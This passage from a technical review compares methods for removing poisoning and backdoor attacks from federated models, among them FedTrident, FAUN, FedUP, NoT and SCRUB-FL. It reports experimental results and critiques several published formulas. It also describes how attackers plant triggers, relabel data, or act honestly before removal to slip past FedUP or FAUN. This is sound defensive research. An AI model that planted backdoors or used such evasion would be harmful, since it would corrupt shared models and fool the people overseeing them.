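When FedTrident expels a client, it subtracts the running sum of that client's accepted updates from the model. A detector checks the updates in every round and discards suspicious ones before they enter the model, so the sum doesn't include them. Each client starts with a rating of 0.8, gains 0.05 for an accepted update and loses 0.15 for a suspicious one. The penalty doubles and then triples if the detector flags the client repeatedly, so three suspicious updates in a row bring a new client's rating to zero, and the server expels it.

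The number of accepted updates varies between rounds, so the sum of a client's updates is not enough to calculate its exact contribution. FedTrident divides this sum by the average number of accepted updates per round. Suppose a client sends 4 for one parameter in a round with 10 accepted updates and 2 in a round with 20. It contributed 4/10 + 2/20 = 0.5, but FedTrident subtracts 6/15 = 0.4. The published pseudocode instead divides by the number of selected clients, which would subtract only 6/20 = 0.3 if 20 clients were selected each round.

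### The M/(M − 1) correction

Subtracting one client's updates leaves the other M − 1 clients' updates still divided by M, the original number of clients in each round. Multiplying the model's remaining change since the start of training by M/(M − 1) corrects this. For example, if ten clients send identical updates that together move a parameter from 0 to 1, subtracting one client's share leaves 0.9, and multiplying by 10/9 restores it to 1.

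Liu and Papadimitratos include this factor in their first formula and then drop it because it is negligible when M is large. With 20 clients it is 1.05, but if the server removes six of the 20, it becomes 20/14, or 1.43, which is no longer negligible.

A better reason for dropping the factor is that it magnifies the earlier updates and with them the error in the unlearned model, as Wu, Zhu and colleagues point out in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*. In the two-parameter example, the honest clients had been counteracting the attacker, so subtraction moved the accuracy parameter a to 4.51 instead of 1. With three clients, the correction would multiply 4.51 by 1.5 and give 6.76, even further from 1. The correction does harm when honest clients were counteracting the attacker, although it helps if they would have sent the same updates without the attack.

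### What subtraction adds in FedTrident

In Liu and Papadimitratos's tests, the attackers relabel pictures of one dangerous road condition as a harmless one, such as standing water as a dry road. The attack success rate (ASR) here is the percentage of pictures from the dangerous class, with no trigger added, that the model assigns to the harmless class. The table gives the ASR for ResNet-18 on three tasks, with 30 of the 100 clients malicious.

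| Defence | Friction | Material | Unevenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (FedAvg) | 30.9 | 44.1 | 50.3 |
| Detection | 14.0 | 10.2 | 11.2 |
| Detection and expulsion | 3.8 | 4.5 | 8.8 |
| Detection, expulsion and subtraction | 1.7 | 1.9 | 5.7 |
| None, but no attack | 5.8 | 3.1 | 9.9 |

Most of the reduction in attack success rate (ASR) comes from detecting and expelling malicious clients. On two of the three tasks, these steps alone bring the ASR below that of an unattacked model, leaving little for subtraction to improve. The honest clients also keep training after each expulsion, which can correct errors that the subtraction introduces.

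The final models make the attackers' chosen mistake less often than the model trained without an attack. On the friction task, the complete FedTrident recognised 88% of the pictures of standing water, compared with 72% for the attack-free model, though their overall accuracy was almost the same. This may be a mild form of overshooting. Honest clients with correctly labelled pictures counteract the relabelling during training, and their effect remains in the model after the server subtracts the attackers' contribution. An error in this direction is relatively safe in a car, but would not be in every application.

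### How much damage subtraction does

Wu, Zhu and colleagues measured the model after subtraction, before any repair. They trained image and text models with ten clients, one of which planted a backdoor from the first round. The data were evenly distributed, and all clients took part in every round. They repaired the model with knowledge distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs. Three of the researchers had described this approach in a 2022 preprint.

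All figures in the table are percentages. GTSRB contains images of German traffic signs, and IMDB contains film reviews. The CIFAR-10 results are for VGG16, one of three networks tested on that dataset.

| Dataset | Accuracy before removal | After subtraction | After distillation | After retraining | ASR before removal | ASR after distillation | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
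| MNIST | 98.9 | 93.6 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 98.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.1 | 25.9 | 91.9 | 92.4 | 98.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.1 | 32.9 | 84.8 | 84.3 | 96.2 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| GTSRB | 99.7 | 11.2 | 99.2 | 99.6 | 96.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| IMDB | 92.4 | 91.6 | 92.9 | 92.4 | 100 | 7.5 | 8.9 |

Removing one client out of ten was enough to ruin three of the five models. The IMDB model was barely affected, probably because the clients only fine-tuned a pretrained language model. Their updates were a small addition to a working model, so an error in removing them did less damage.

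Directly after subtraction, the ASR was zero or close to it on all the image datasets. Wu, Zhu and colleagues say that subtraction guarantees this because only the attacker's updates carry the backdoor, so the initial model plus the honest updates cannot contain it. This holds for the parameter b in the two-parameter example, which the honest clients never changed. It does not prove the claim for a neural network, where the honest clients computed their updates on a backdoored model and the effect of one update depends on all the others. A low ASR is also not good evidence when the model recognises only 11% of traffic signs, since such a model rarely gives any particular answer reliably. The results after distillation are more convincing because the models work again and the ASR is still low.

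### Repair by distillation

The poisoned model serves as the teacher, and the damaged model left after subtraction is the student. The server gives both models the same inputs and trains the student to reproduce the teacher's outputs. The inputs need no labels, and the clients do not have to take part.

The student copies the teacher's probabilities for all classes, not just its top answer. If zk is the teacher's raw score for class k, the probability is

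pk = exp(zk/τ) / Σ exp(zj/τ)

where the sum runs over all classes and τ is a number called the temperature. Raw scores of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2% at τ = 1, and 51%, 31% and 19% at τ = 4. A higher temperature therefore makes it easier for the student to learn which wrong answers the teacher considers almost right. The training loss for each input is

τ² · KL(p of the teacher, p of the student)

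KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Crab uses to compare models. The factor τ² makes up for the smaller gradients that a high temperature produces. After training, the server sets τ back to 1.

The backdoor should not pass to the student if the server's data contain no triggers, because the backdoored teacher behaves normally on inputs without them. When Wu, Zhu and colleagues added triggered pictures to the server's MNIST data, the student stayed clean as long as those pictures made up less than 10% of the data. The server's data may also contain triggers that occur naturally, such as cars with stripes, but these are rare. The researchers counted 21 such pictures among 6,000 in CIFAR-10.

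Distillation also worked when the clients' MNIST data were non-IID, with an ASR below 0.2% at every level of unevenness tested. However, the server had as many examples as one client, drawn from the same source as the clients' data. A server with fewer or less similar examples might not restore accuracy as well.

The method is much less suitable after an untargeted attack. The Trim attack lowered the accuracy of Zhao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model to 31%, and a student that imitates this model would learn its mistakes. Wu, Zhu and colleagues' full formula allows the server to train the student on correct labels as well, but the poisoned teacher would then contribute little.

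### Does the subtraction itself matter?

Distillation retrains the model on clean inputs, so it might remove the backdoor without any subtraction. Wu, Zhu and colleagues ran several comparisons that help separate the effects of the two steps. The results below are for the same CIFAR-10 network, in percent.

| Recovery | Accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Honest fine-tuning without subtraction | 84.2 | 94.3 |
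| Subtraction, then honest fine-tuning | 84.3 | 0.6 |
| Subtraction, then distillation | 84.8 | 2.2 |
| Distillation into an untrained model | 78.6 | 1.7 |
| Retraining from scratch | 84.3 | 3.8 |

Honest fine-tuning alone left the backdoor mostly intact, with an ASR between 76% and 100% across all the datasets and networks. Wu, Zhu and colleagues do not give the number of fine-tuning rounds. The same kind of fine-tuning removed the backdoor when it followed subtraction.

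It is less clear what kind of difference subtraction made. It may have removed the backdoor, or it may have damaged the network so badly that the backdoor stopped working along with everything else, in which case training on clean data would restore only the ordinary task. Distillation into an untrained model also gave a low ASR, so the server can get rid of a backdoor without targeting the attacker's contribution. The advantage of subtraction is accuracy, because the damaged model, although it scored only 32.9%, was a better starting point than an untrained one.

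In another of their tests, four attackers planted four separate backdoors in an MNIST model, and the server subtracted only one attacker's updates. The other three backdoors still worked, but distillation then reduced them to a low level as well. When the four attackers had instead each trained the model on one part of a larger trigger, the complete trigger still worked after the server subtracted one attacker's updates and distilled the model. The server had to subtract the updates of at least two attackers to disable it.

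### Estimating the error instead of repairing it

*Fast-FedUL* (Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) aims to avoid the damage instead of repairing it. For each round, the server estimates the skew, which is the distortion that the malicious client has caused indirectly through the other clients' updates. The server removes this estimated skew along with the malicious client's own updates, so it needs no extra training or data.

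The estimate relies on a Lipschitz condition, which limits how much a client's update can change when the model changes by a given amount. The condition limits only the size of the change, while FedRecover's Hessian also approximates its direction. Huynh and colleagues accept that an exact calculation is impossible and derive an upper limit on how far the result can be from a retrained model.

Fast-FedUL also saves storage by keeping only some clients' updates in each round. It divides each stored update by the probability that it was selected, so an update with a one-in-four chance of selection counts four times. The sum of these weighted updates equals the full sum on average, though not necessarily in any one round.

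In tests with backdoors, Huynh and colleagues report an attack success rate of 0.01%, an accuracy of up to 98% and a speed 1,000 times that of retraining. They also object that distillation violates the clients' privacy because the server needs direct access to their data. The server in Wu, Zhu and colleagues' experiments used separate data, so the objection does not apply there, but it would apply to a server without suitable data of its own. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) also use unlearning on the server in *FAST* to eliminate malicious clients, which they call terminals.

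### How FAUN works

FAUN, the method of Zhao and colleagues, uses only each malicious client's last few updates and a small clean proxy dataset, so it needs neither the complete history nor a sum over it. It relies on the honest clients to repair the model. Zhao and colleagues assume that attackers push the model in a consistent direction, so their recent updates also represent their earlier ones.

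The server begins with the poisoned model. For each malicious client i, it averages the last ten updates and calls the result ui. It then looks for a small addition δi that would make this average update as harmful as possible:

δi = the δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε that maximises ℓ(ŵ(t) − ui − δ)

ŵ(t) is the current model and ℓ is its loss on the proxy dataset. The number ε limits the length of δ and is 1 by default. The server searches by projected gradient ascent: it takes 30 steps of size 0.05 in the direction that raises the loss and shortens δ to length 1 whenever it becomes longer.

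The sum ui + δi is the client's adversarial update. The server averages these over all malicious clients to obtain the elimination update v(t), and then changes the model as follows:

ŵ(t+1) = ŵ(t) − η · A(honest gradients) − λ(t) · v(t)

The second term is an ordinary training step with the honest clients, and the third is the elimination step. λ(t) is 1 for the first ten rounds and 0 afterwards, so from round 11 the honest clients just continue training. Recovery takes 50 rounds, compared with 200 for the original training. In each elimination round, the server searches for new δi because the model has changed, but it reuses the same averages ui.

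The server must keep the last ten updates from every client, since it doesn't yet know which clients are malicious. With 20 clients, that means storing 200 updates instead of 4,000 for the complete history. This short window also limits the method. If an attacker installs a backdoor by model replacement and then behaves honestly for ten rounds before being detected, the average no longer includes the attack.

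### Recovery on three datasets

The table compares FAUN with retraining from scratch, in percent. The accuracy columns refer to clean inputs.

| Dataset | Accuracy after Trim attack, FAUN | Accuracy after Trim attack, retraining | ASR after backdoor, FAUN | ASR after backdoor, retraining | Accuracy after backdoor, FAUN | Accuracy after backdoor, retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3 | 97.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 97.3 | 97.8 |
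| CIFAR-10 | 82.2 | 84.5 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 84.4 | 84.5 |
| AG News | 89.4 | 90.3 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 90.2 | 90.3 |

FAUN's accuracy fell furthest below that of retraining on CIFAR-10 after the Trim attack, at 82.2% compared with 84.5%. Its attack success rate was low but still several times that of the retrained model on CIFAR-10 (1.3% compared with 0.2%) and on AG News. On MNIST, recovery took 124 seconds, less than a third of the time for retraining.

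Zhao and colleagues also varied the share of malicious clients and tested non-IID data. The ASR stayed below 3% throughout.

### The sign of the elimination step

FAUN is meant to cancel the malicious contribution, but its published formulas appear to reinforce it. In Zhao and colleagues' training step, the server subtracts the clients' gradients, as is standard. Cancelling the malicious gradients would therefore require adding them back, but the elimination step subtracts them again, which repeats the attack.

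The formula for δi leads to the same conclusion. The server chooses δi to make the model's loss at the point ŵ(t) − ui − δi as high as it can. With one malicious client and λ(t) = 1, the elimination step moves the model to exactly this point, apart from the honest training step in the same round. With several malicious clients, it moves the model to the average of the points found for each client.

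If the updates are read as changes to the model instead of gradients, subtracting a malicious change would cancel it, but the training formula would then need a plus sign, and the search for δi would have to maximise the loss at ŵ(t) + ui + δi. Under either reading, at least one formula has the wrong sign for a step that cancels the attack.

With gradients, a cancelling step would be

ŵ(t+1) = ŵ(t) − η · A(honest gradients) + λ(t) · v(t)

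The elimination steps must also be the right size. In the two-parameter example, the attacker's gradient for the backdoor parameter b is always −1, so the average of its last ten updates is also −1. Leaving out δ, ten elimination steps with the published sign raise b from 1.67 to 11.67. With the opposite sign, each step lowers b by 1, but the attacker had raised it by only 1/6 per round, so b ends at −8.33. The ten steps return b to 0 only if the sign is reversed and λ is 1/6.

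If m of n clients are malicious and send the same gradients for R rounds, the server must apply a total correction of η · R · m/n times their average gradient to undo them. In Zhao and colleagues' default setting, with 200 rounds and 6 malicious clients out of 20, this is 60η times the average. Ten elimination rounds with λ = 1 apply ten times the average, which is correct only if η is 1/6. The learning rate they report is 0.01, though it may apply only to the clients' local training. At that rate, the correct total would be 0.6 times the average, so even with the right sign the server would overshoot by a factor of almost 17.

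Finally, the malicious clients never sent δi, so a step that includes it cannot exactly cancel their contribution, whatever its sign.

### What the results can be evidence of

Zhao and colleagues' procedure evidently worked, since the recovered models are accurate and have a low ASR. But the results do not show that it worked by cancelling the malicious updates. A step towards high loss could instead have disrupted the network, including the backdoor, and the honest clients would then have retrained it on the ordinary task using trigger-free data. Wu, Zhu and colleagues' distillation into an untrained model shows that training without triggers can produce a low ASR even when the server subtracts nothing.

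Zhao and colleagues don't describe a test that isolates the effect of the elimination step. They would have to expel the malicious clients and let the honest ones train the poisoned model for the same 50 rounds without elimination. Their ablation varies the number of elimination rounds, but the smallest number they discuss is two. The ASR was already below 10% with two rounds, and below 1% with eight or more. They also used a membership inference attack after the Trim attack. The success rate of membership inference fell to around 50%, the level of guessing, after two elimination rounds.

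More elimination appears to help in these figures, but every elimination round also includes a round of honest training. If Zhao and colleagues measured the models directly after the elimination rounds, those with more elimination had also received more honest training. If they always completed the full 50 rounds, the comparison is fairer, but it still doesn't distinguish cancellation from disruption. They say that accuracy is already high before most of the fine-tuning. If they mean directly after elimination, this is hard to reconcile with a step that seeks the highest loss, and would be evidence against disruption.

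There is some reason to think honest training alone would not have been enough against backdoors. It left the ASR at 76% or more in Wu, Zhu and colleagues' tests, and Romandini and colleagues still found part of the attackers' influence after ten rounds. But both studies used different settings from FAUN's, and neither shows what 50 rounds would achieve on Zhao and colleagues' models.

The case for the elimination step is weaker after a Trim attack, because honest training alone can restore ordinary accuracy. By default, FAUN runs for 50 rounds with five passes over the clients' data per round, or 250 passes in total. Romandini and colleagues retrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from scratch in only 69 to 168 passes. FAUN reached 82.2% accuracy with the same network and dataset. If Zhao and colleagues used their default settings there too, the honest clients may have trained enough to reach a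 similar accuracy from an untrained model.

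## Can the damage be removed without a stored history?

FAUN stores each client's last ten updates instead of the complete history, but a server can remove the damage with even less. Storing less matters because a complete history took up to 200 GB in Cao and colleagues' tests of FedRecover. They estimate it would take about 100 TB for a million clients that each take part in 100 rounds with a small image network.

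Four methods start from the final poisoned model and need no stored training history. FedUP and NoT deliberately damage the model, then rely on the honest clients to repair it. SCRUB-FL and plain fine-tuning train the poisoned model further on the server with clean data.

### How FedUP chooses the weights to delete

FedUP uses only the models that the clients sent in the last round and the global model from which that round started. Once a detector has identified the malicious clients, the recovery works as follows:

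1. The server averages the honest clients' models and, separately, the malicious clients' models.
2. For each weight, it squares the difference between the two averages.
3. It multiplies the result by the weight's value in the global model.
4. It ranks the weights in each layer by this score and selects a fixed share from the top.
5. It takes the average of the honest models and sets the selected weights to zero.
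6. The honest clients train this pruned model for a few rounds.

The score of a weight is therefore

score = (m − h)² · w

where m is the malicious average, h is the honest average and w is the global model's value. In a converged model, m and h differ clearly only for the contested weights. The factor w favours weights that strongly affect the model's output.

The server prunes only convolutional layers, which slide small filters across a picture, and dense layers, which connect every input to every output. Romandini and colleagues warn that pruning every type of layer can badly degrade the network. Pruned weights stay in the model and can become nonzero again during recovery, but only the honest clients influence them.

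### A six-weight example

Suppose a layer has six weights and there are three honest clients for every malicious one. In the table, the average over all clients equals the old global value for every weight, so the model has stopped changing, although the two groups' values differ for five of the six weights.

| Weight | Global value | Honest average | Malicious average | Squared difference | Score with the signed value | Score with the magnitude |
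|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −0.9 | −0.5 | 0.16 | −0.128 | 0.128 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −0.05 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| 5 | −0.2 | −0.25 | −0.05 | 0.04 | −0.008 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.024 | 0.024 |

If the server prunes a third of the weights and ranks them by magnitude, it deletes weights 2 and 4. It keeps weight 1, the largest, because it is undisputed, and weight 3, the most disputed, because it is too small to have much effect. The honest clients then start recovery training from the weights 0.9, 0, −0.05, 0, −0.25 and 0.55.

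The paper describes pruning high-magnitude weights, but its printed algorithm multiplies by each weight's signed value instead of its magnitude. Weight 2 then gets the lowest score instead of the highest, and the server deletes weights 4 and 3. In a real layer, about half the weights are usually negative, so a server that prunes 10% by this formula would hardly ever delete a negative weight.

The pseudocode probably just omits an absolute value. If the experiments used the formula as printed, FedUP worked even though it spared about half of the contested weights, and the recovery rounds must have removed more of the damage than the paper's explanation suggests.

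### How much to prune

The server has to prune enough weights to remove the attack without destroying what the model learned from honest clients. Romandini and colleagues base the share of weights to prune on how similar the honest clients' data are. When the data are evenly distributed (IID), malicious weights stand out more clearly, and any honest client can help restore knowledge that the pruning removed. Natural forgetting is also slower with such data, so the server should prune more.

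The server cannot see the data, so it measures the cosine similarity between the last layers of the clients' models. It rescales this number and calculates the share P:

z = (similarity − 0.5) / 0.5

P = 0.01 + 0.14 · z⁵

The fifth power keeps the share small unless the clients are very similar. In the experiments, the similarity was 0.89 for non-IID data, which gives z = 0.78 and a share of 5%. For IID data, the similarity was 0.99, which gives z = 0.98. The paper reports a share of about 10% for IID data, but the formula gives 13.7%.

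The formula's constants come from experience with these experiments. In a test without attackers, Romandini and colleagues pruned 30%, twice the formula's maximum.

### Is the limit on recovery rounds a proven one?

Romandini and colleagues propose an upper limit on the number of recovery rounds R:

R ≤ R* · P, rounded up

R* is the number of rounds that retraining from scratch would take. If retraining takes 40 rounds and the server prunes 5% of the weights, recovery should take at most two rounds.

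The paper proposes this limit as an estimate, without deriving it, and reports that it held in all tests. However, its tables contain an exception among the 30 settings. With non-IID CIFAR-10 data, label flipping and 6 malicious clients out of 20, retraining took 75 rounds and the server pruned 3%. This gives a limit of three rounds, but recovery took four.

The recovery time also depends on which weights the server prunes, so the share pruned cannot determine it alone. In one ablation, the server pruned the same share but chose the malicious clients' largest weights. Recovery typically took 8 to 10 rounds, whereas the formula allows at most five in any of the backdoor settings. The formula also implies that a server that prunes almost nothing needs almost no recovery, even though most of the attack would still be in the model.

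### How FedUP performed

The tests used 5, 10 or 20 clients, of which between 30% and just under half were malicious. In the label-flipping attack, each malicious client changed 10% of its labels, choosing classes that a clean model already tends to confuse, which makes the attack harder to notice. The backdoor attack was the same one used in the test of natural forgetting.

Recovery took one to four rounds, compared with 19 to 75 for retraining. The backdoor's success rate fell from 73–93% to 2–5%, close to the 1–4% of retrained models. After label-flipping attacks, the recovered model's accuracy on the malicious data was within two percentage points of the retrained model's in every setting.

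Accuracy on clean test data ended no more than two points below the poisoned model's. That is a good result after a backdoor attack, which barely affects clean accuracy. After label flipping, a comparison with the retrained models would be more informative, but the tables give only those models' accuracy on malicious data.

The tables report FedUP's results at the pruning share that worked best in each setting, which was 10–12% for IID data and 3–6% for non-IID data. Romandini and colleagues could identify that share because they had the malicious data to test on. A server facing a real backdoor would not have that data and would have to rely on the general rule of 10% for IID data and 5% for non-IID data. The researchers say that slightly different shares make little difference, and most of the best shares are close to the rule's.

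Choosing the right weights to prune clearly helped. Pruning random weights removed more of the attack than honest training alone, but some of it remained after ten recovery rounds. Pruning the malicious clients' largest weights removed the attack, but it took longer and sometimes failed to restore the original accuracy.

### When the last round is misleading

Romandini and colleagues state as a theorem that FedUP removes the malicious influence as long as honest clients are in the majority. Their proof assumes that the weights on which honest and malicious clients differ most are responsible for the attack, which is plausible but is the claim that needs proving.

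The earlier two-parameter example shows how the assumption can fail. At the start of the tenth round, the accuracy parameter a is −0.49 and the backdoor parameter b is 1.5. Honest clients would move a to 0.26, while the attacker would move it to −1.99. Their updates differ much less on b, which honest clients would leave at 1.5 and the attacker would raise to 2. When the parameters are ranked by magnitude, a scores 2.45 and b scores 0.375. A server that prunes one parameter would therefore reset a, which honest training would have repaired anyway, and leave the backdoor in place.

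If the attacker instead treated a as an honest client would and pushed only b, the groups would disagree only about b, and pruning b would remove the backdoor completely. Most backdoor attacks are closer to this case, because the malicious clients also train on clean data.

FedUP also depends on what the malicious clients sent in the last round. In the experiments, they were still attacking when the server removed them. An attacker who installs a backdoor and then trains honestly for a single round would leave FedUP with little evidence of the attack, whereas FAUN uses the last ten rounds. The same problem arises when the server selects only some of the clients in each round and the last selection included no malicious ones.

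### Negating a layer

In *NoT* (Khalil, Brunswic and colleagues, 2025), the server multiplies all weights in the first layer by −1, without trying to find the malicious ones, and the remaining clients then train the model as usual. The server needs to know who the malicious clients are only to exclude them from this training.

Suppose a neuron in the first layer computes max(0, 2x). It outputs 2 for x = 1 and 0 for x = −1. Negating its weight gives max(0, −2x), which responds to −1 instead of 1. The model's predictions collapse because the later layers are adapted to the original signals. But the first layer keeps much of its structure. A filter that detected a light-to-dark edge now detects a dark-to-light edge in the same position, which is more useful than a random filter.

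The purpose of the collapse is to speed up forgetting. Khalil and colleagues measure unlearning by the gap δ between the model's loss on the removed data and its loss on the remaining data. Leaving out the randomness of training, they prove that changing this gap takes a training time t of at least

t ≥ (δ(t) − δ(0))² / (c² · (F(0) − F(t)))

F is the loss on the remaining data, and c limits how quickly the gap can change as the model moves. Gradient descent moves the model only as far as the falling loss allows. A converged model's loss can barely fall further, so honest training alone changes it slowly. If negation raises the starting loss so that it can fall 100 times as far, the minimum time is 100 times shorter. The theorem gives only a minimum, so a high starting loss makes fast unlearning possible but does not guarantee it.

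Khalil and colleagues also prove that, for some activation functions such as tanh, negation preserves what each layer contributes to a good solution. Their proof does not cover ReLU, which the neuron above and ResNet-18 both use. They only conjecture that something similar holds for ReLU.

Negating more layers strengthens the forgetting but slows the recovery, and it can even have no effect. A convolutional layer C often feeds into a normalisation layer, which subtracts a mean μ and divides by a spread σ. If the server negates both layers, the signs cancel:

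(−Cx − (−μ)) / (−σ) = (Cx − μ) / σ

### Why NoT needs more rounds than FedUP

Khalil and colleagues tested NoT on a backdoor attack in which one of ten clients put a trigger on 80% of its pictures and labelled them "airplane". They used Caltech-101, a set of photographs in 101 categories, and a vision transformer, a large image model. After NoT, the model's accuracy on that client's data was 15.6%, almost the same as after retraining (15.7%), while ordinary fine-tuning by the honest clients left it at 23.2%. But NoT used only 19% less communication than retraining. FCU, a rival method, achieved a similar result with 40% less, but it uses the removed client's data, which an attacker has no reason to provide.

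Romandini and colleagues reimplemented NoT and compared it with FedUP after their own backdoor attack. The table gives the number of rounds.

| Clients (malicious) | Retraining, IID | FedUP, IID | NoT, IID | Retraining, non-IID | FedUP, non-IID | NoT, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (2) | 33 | 2 | 10 | 40 | 2 | 20 |
| 10 (3) | 31 | 2 | 5 | 32 | 2 | 20 |
| 10 (4) | 26 | 1 | 6 | 23 | 1 | 20 |
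| 20 (9) | 37 | 3 | 10 | 47 | 2 | 12 |

Both methods removed the backdoor, but NoT needed 5 to 20 rounds to recover. With 4 malicious clients out of 10 and non-IID data, it was barely faster than retraining. In some non-IID tests, it had not fully recovered after 20 rounds. With five clients, for example, clean accuracy was 71%, compared with 75% before unlearning.

The likely reason is that negation disrupts the whole first layer, whether or not the attackers influenced it. All later layers depend on that layer, so the honest clients have to retrain much more of the network than after FedUP's selective pruning. However, NoT has one advantage over FedUP, which is that attackers cannot escape it by behaving well just before the server removes them, because it does not depend on what they sent in the last round.

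### Imitating the trigger

FedUP and NoT both need a list of malicious clients and the help of the honest ones. *SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove a backdoor without either. The server trains the model to stop reacting to pictures that resemble those containing the backdoor's trigger. The server has no copy of the trigger, so it collects hints about it from the clients during the original training.

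In every round, each client's software searches the client's own data for suspicious examples. It calculates a score for each example from the features that the network extracts from it:

s = (h − h̄) · v

Here h is the example's list of features, h̄ is the average for its class, and v is the direction in which the features of that class vary most. Triggered pictures share a mark, so their features should line up along one direction. The software flags an example if its score is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average score for its class. It also divides each class into two groups with k-means and flags everything in the smaller group.

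The client then trains a generative adversarial network, which is a pair of networks, on the flagged pictures. The generator turns random noise into pictures, and the second network tries to tell these from the flagged ones, which teaches the generator to imitate the flagged ones. The client sends the generator to the server with its normal update, and the server averages all the generators.

When training ends, the server generates 1,000 pictures with the averaged generator and retrains the global model for ten passes to minimise

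loss = 3 · H(prediction for a generated picture, equal probabilities) + H(prediction for a clean picture, correct label)

H is the cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far a prediction is from its target. With ten classes, the first term pushes the model towards giving each class a 10% probability for a generated picture. The second term preserves the model's accuracy on 500 clean, labelled examples.

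Wehbi and colleagues tested this with 100 clients, 20% to 40% of them malicious. The attackers used a single trigger, several triggers with different targets, or several triggers that worked only in combination. The table gives the averages in percent. Fine-Pruning removes neurons that are inactive on clean data and then fine-tunes the model, while Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger from the finished model.

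| Defence | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ASR | GTSRB accuracy | GTSRB ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.67 | 98.39 | 96.18 | 99.08 |
| Fine-Pruning | 72.65 | 8.67 | 42.43 | 9.78 |
| Neural Cleanse | 66.98 | 12.70 | 37.26 | 8.62 |
| SCRUB-FL | 77.88 | 4.04 | 91.23 | 3.88 |

SCRUB-FL had the lowest attack success rate (ASR) on both datasets and kept far more accuracy on the traffic signs than the other two repairs. It still lowered accuracy by four to five percentage points. The paper has no comparison with retraining, so it is not clear how much of this loss a server could have avoided.

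### What SCRUB-FL takes for granted

The method assumes that attackers poison their data but otherwise follow the protocol, including when they train the generator. Under the usual threat model, a malicious client could instead train its generator on clean pictures or send random numbers, and the server would include either in its average.

The generated pictures may also resemble triggered ones less than the method requires. Each client flags the smaller group in every class, so even an honest client flags some clean pictures. Each attacker poisoned 30% of its data, and only about 6% to 12% of all pictures carried a trigger. The averaged generator therefore probably reflects many unusual but harmless pictures.

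The ablation tests only the two ways of flagging examples, so it doesn't show what the 500 clean examples achieve without the generated pictures. Its figures also conflict. For a single-trigger attack by 40% of the clients, leaving out the feature score lowers accuracy from 69% to 38% according to the text, but from 77% to 69% according to the table.

The clean examples came from the test set, so they matched the test data perfectly. A real server would have to collect and label its own. Clients also do extra computation long before anyone detects an attack, because in every round they train the generator for 20 passes over the flagged pictures.

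### Fine-tuning on clean server data

If the server already has clean labelled data, it can continue training the poisoned model on that data. In the MNIST test described earlier, the server made 100 passes over about 1,000 examples, or about 100,000 images in total. A single client processes 64,000 images in a full retraining of 2,000 rounds, so the extra training is little work for a server, and the clients do nothing.

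Representative data can be hard to get. The error rose sharply when Cao and colleagues kept the number of examples at 1,000 but made some digits more common than others. Training a model mostly on 1s and 7s makes it worse at the other digits. Many organisations use federated learning because they cannot collect representative data centrally, and a server cannot easily check whether its own sample matches data it has never seen.

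MNIST is also an easy task, on which a model can learn a lot from 1,000 examples. Fine-Pruning also ends with fine-tuning on clean data, yet it left the traffic-sign model with only 42% accuracy. The pruning may have caused most of that loss, so this is only indirect evidence that fine-tuning works less well on harder tasks.

It is also uncertain how reliably fine-tuning removes a backdoor. In Wu, Zhu and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning by honest clients left the backdoor mostly intact, even though those clients had more data than a typical server would. The MNIST server may have done better because of its 100 passes, but no experiment compares the server's fine-tuning with the clients' under the same conditions.

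### What replaces the history

Each method replaces the stored history with something else that the server must have.

| Method | List of malicious clients | Kept from training | Clean server data | Clients' extra work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedUP | Yes | Client models from the last round and the global model before it | None | 1–4 recovery rounds |
| NoT | Yes | Final model only | None | 5–20 recovery rounds |
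| SCRUB-FL | No | Final model and averaged generator | 500 labelled examples | Training a generator in every original round |
| Fine-tuning | No | Final model only | About 1,000 labelled examples on MNIST | None |

FedUP suits a server that detects the attackers while they are still active and can get help from the honest clients. NoT is the fallback if the attackers are no longer active or the server did not keep the last round's models. If the honest clients have left, the server can use only the methods that rely on clean data it holds itself, and SCRUB-FL is an option only if the server set it up before training began.

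Published tests of FedUP, NoT and SCRUB-FL cover backdoors, and those of FedUP also cover label flipping, but none covers the Trim attack. That attack could be harder to remove with FedUP, because the malicious clients oppose the honest ones on nearly every weight, so no small group of weights stands out. SCRUB-FL has no triggered pictures to imitate, because the attack doesn't use any. However, fine-tuning did restore accuracy after a Trim attack on MNIST.

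## How do the methods compare with retraining in accuracy, speed and cost?

Zhao and colleagues compared their method, FAUN, with FedRecover, FedEraser, Crab and retraining on the same task. They trained a small image network on MNIST for 200 rounds, using evenly distributed data and 20 clients, 6 of them malicious. The table gives times in seconds and all other figures in percent.

| Method | Accuracy after Trim attack | Time | ASR after backdoor attack | Clean accuracy after backdoor attack | Time |
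|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAUN | 96.3 | 124 | 0.5 | 97.3 | 124 |
| Crab | 93.6 | 376 | 0.8 | 93.7 | 338 |
| Retraining | 97.8 | 406 | 0.3 | 97.8 | 406 |
| FedEraser | 95.3 | 490 | 1.1 | 91.8 | 490 |
| FedRecover | 92.7 | 790 | 0.5 | 90.4 | 744 |

Every method removed the backdoor almost completely, cutting the attack success rate (ASR) from 99.8% in the poisoned model to 1.1% or less. The remaining differences between the methods amount to fewer than 100 of MNIST's 10,000 test images, and the paper gives no margins of error.

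The methods differ more in accuracy. After the Trim attack, the retrained model misclassified 2.2% of the test images, FAUN's model 3.7% and FedRecover's 7.3%. The backdoor attack had not reduced accuracy on clean inputs, but recovery with Crab, FedEraser or FedRecover lowered it by 4 to 7 percentage points.

### Why FedRecover took longer than retraining

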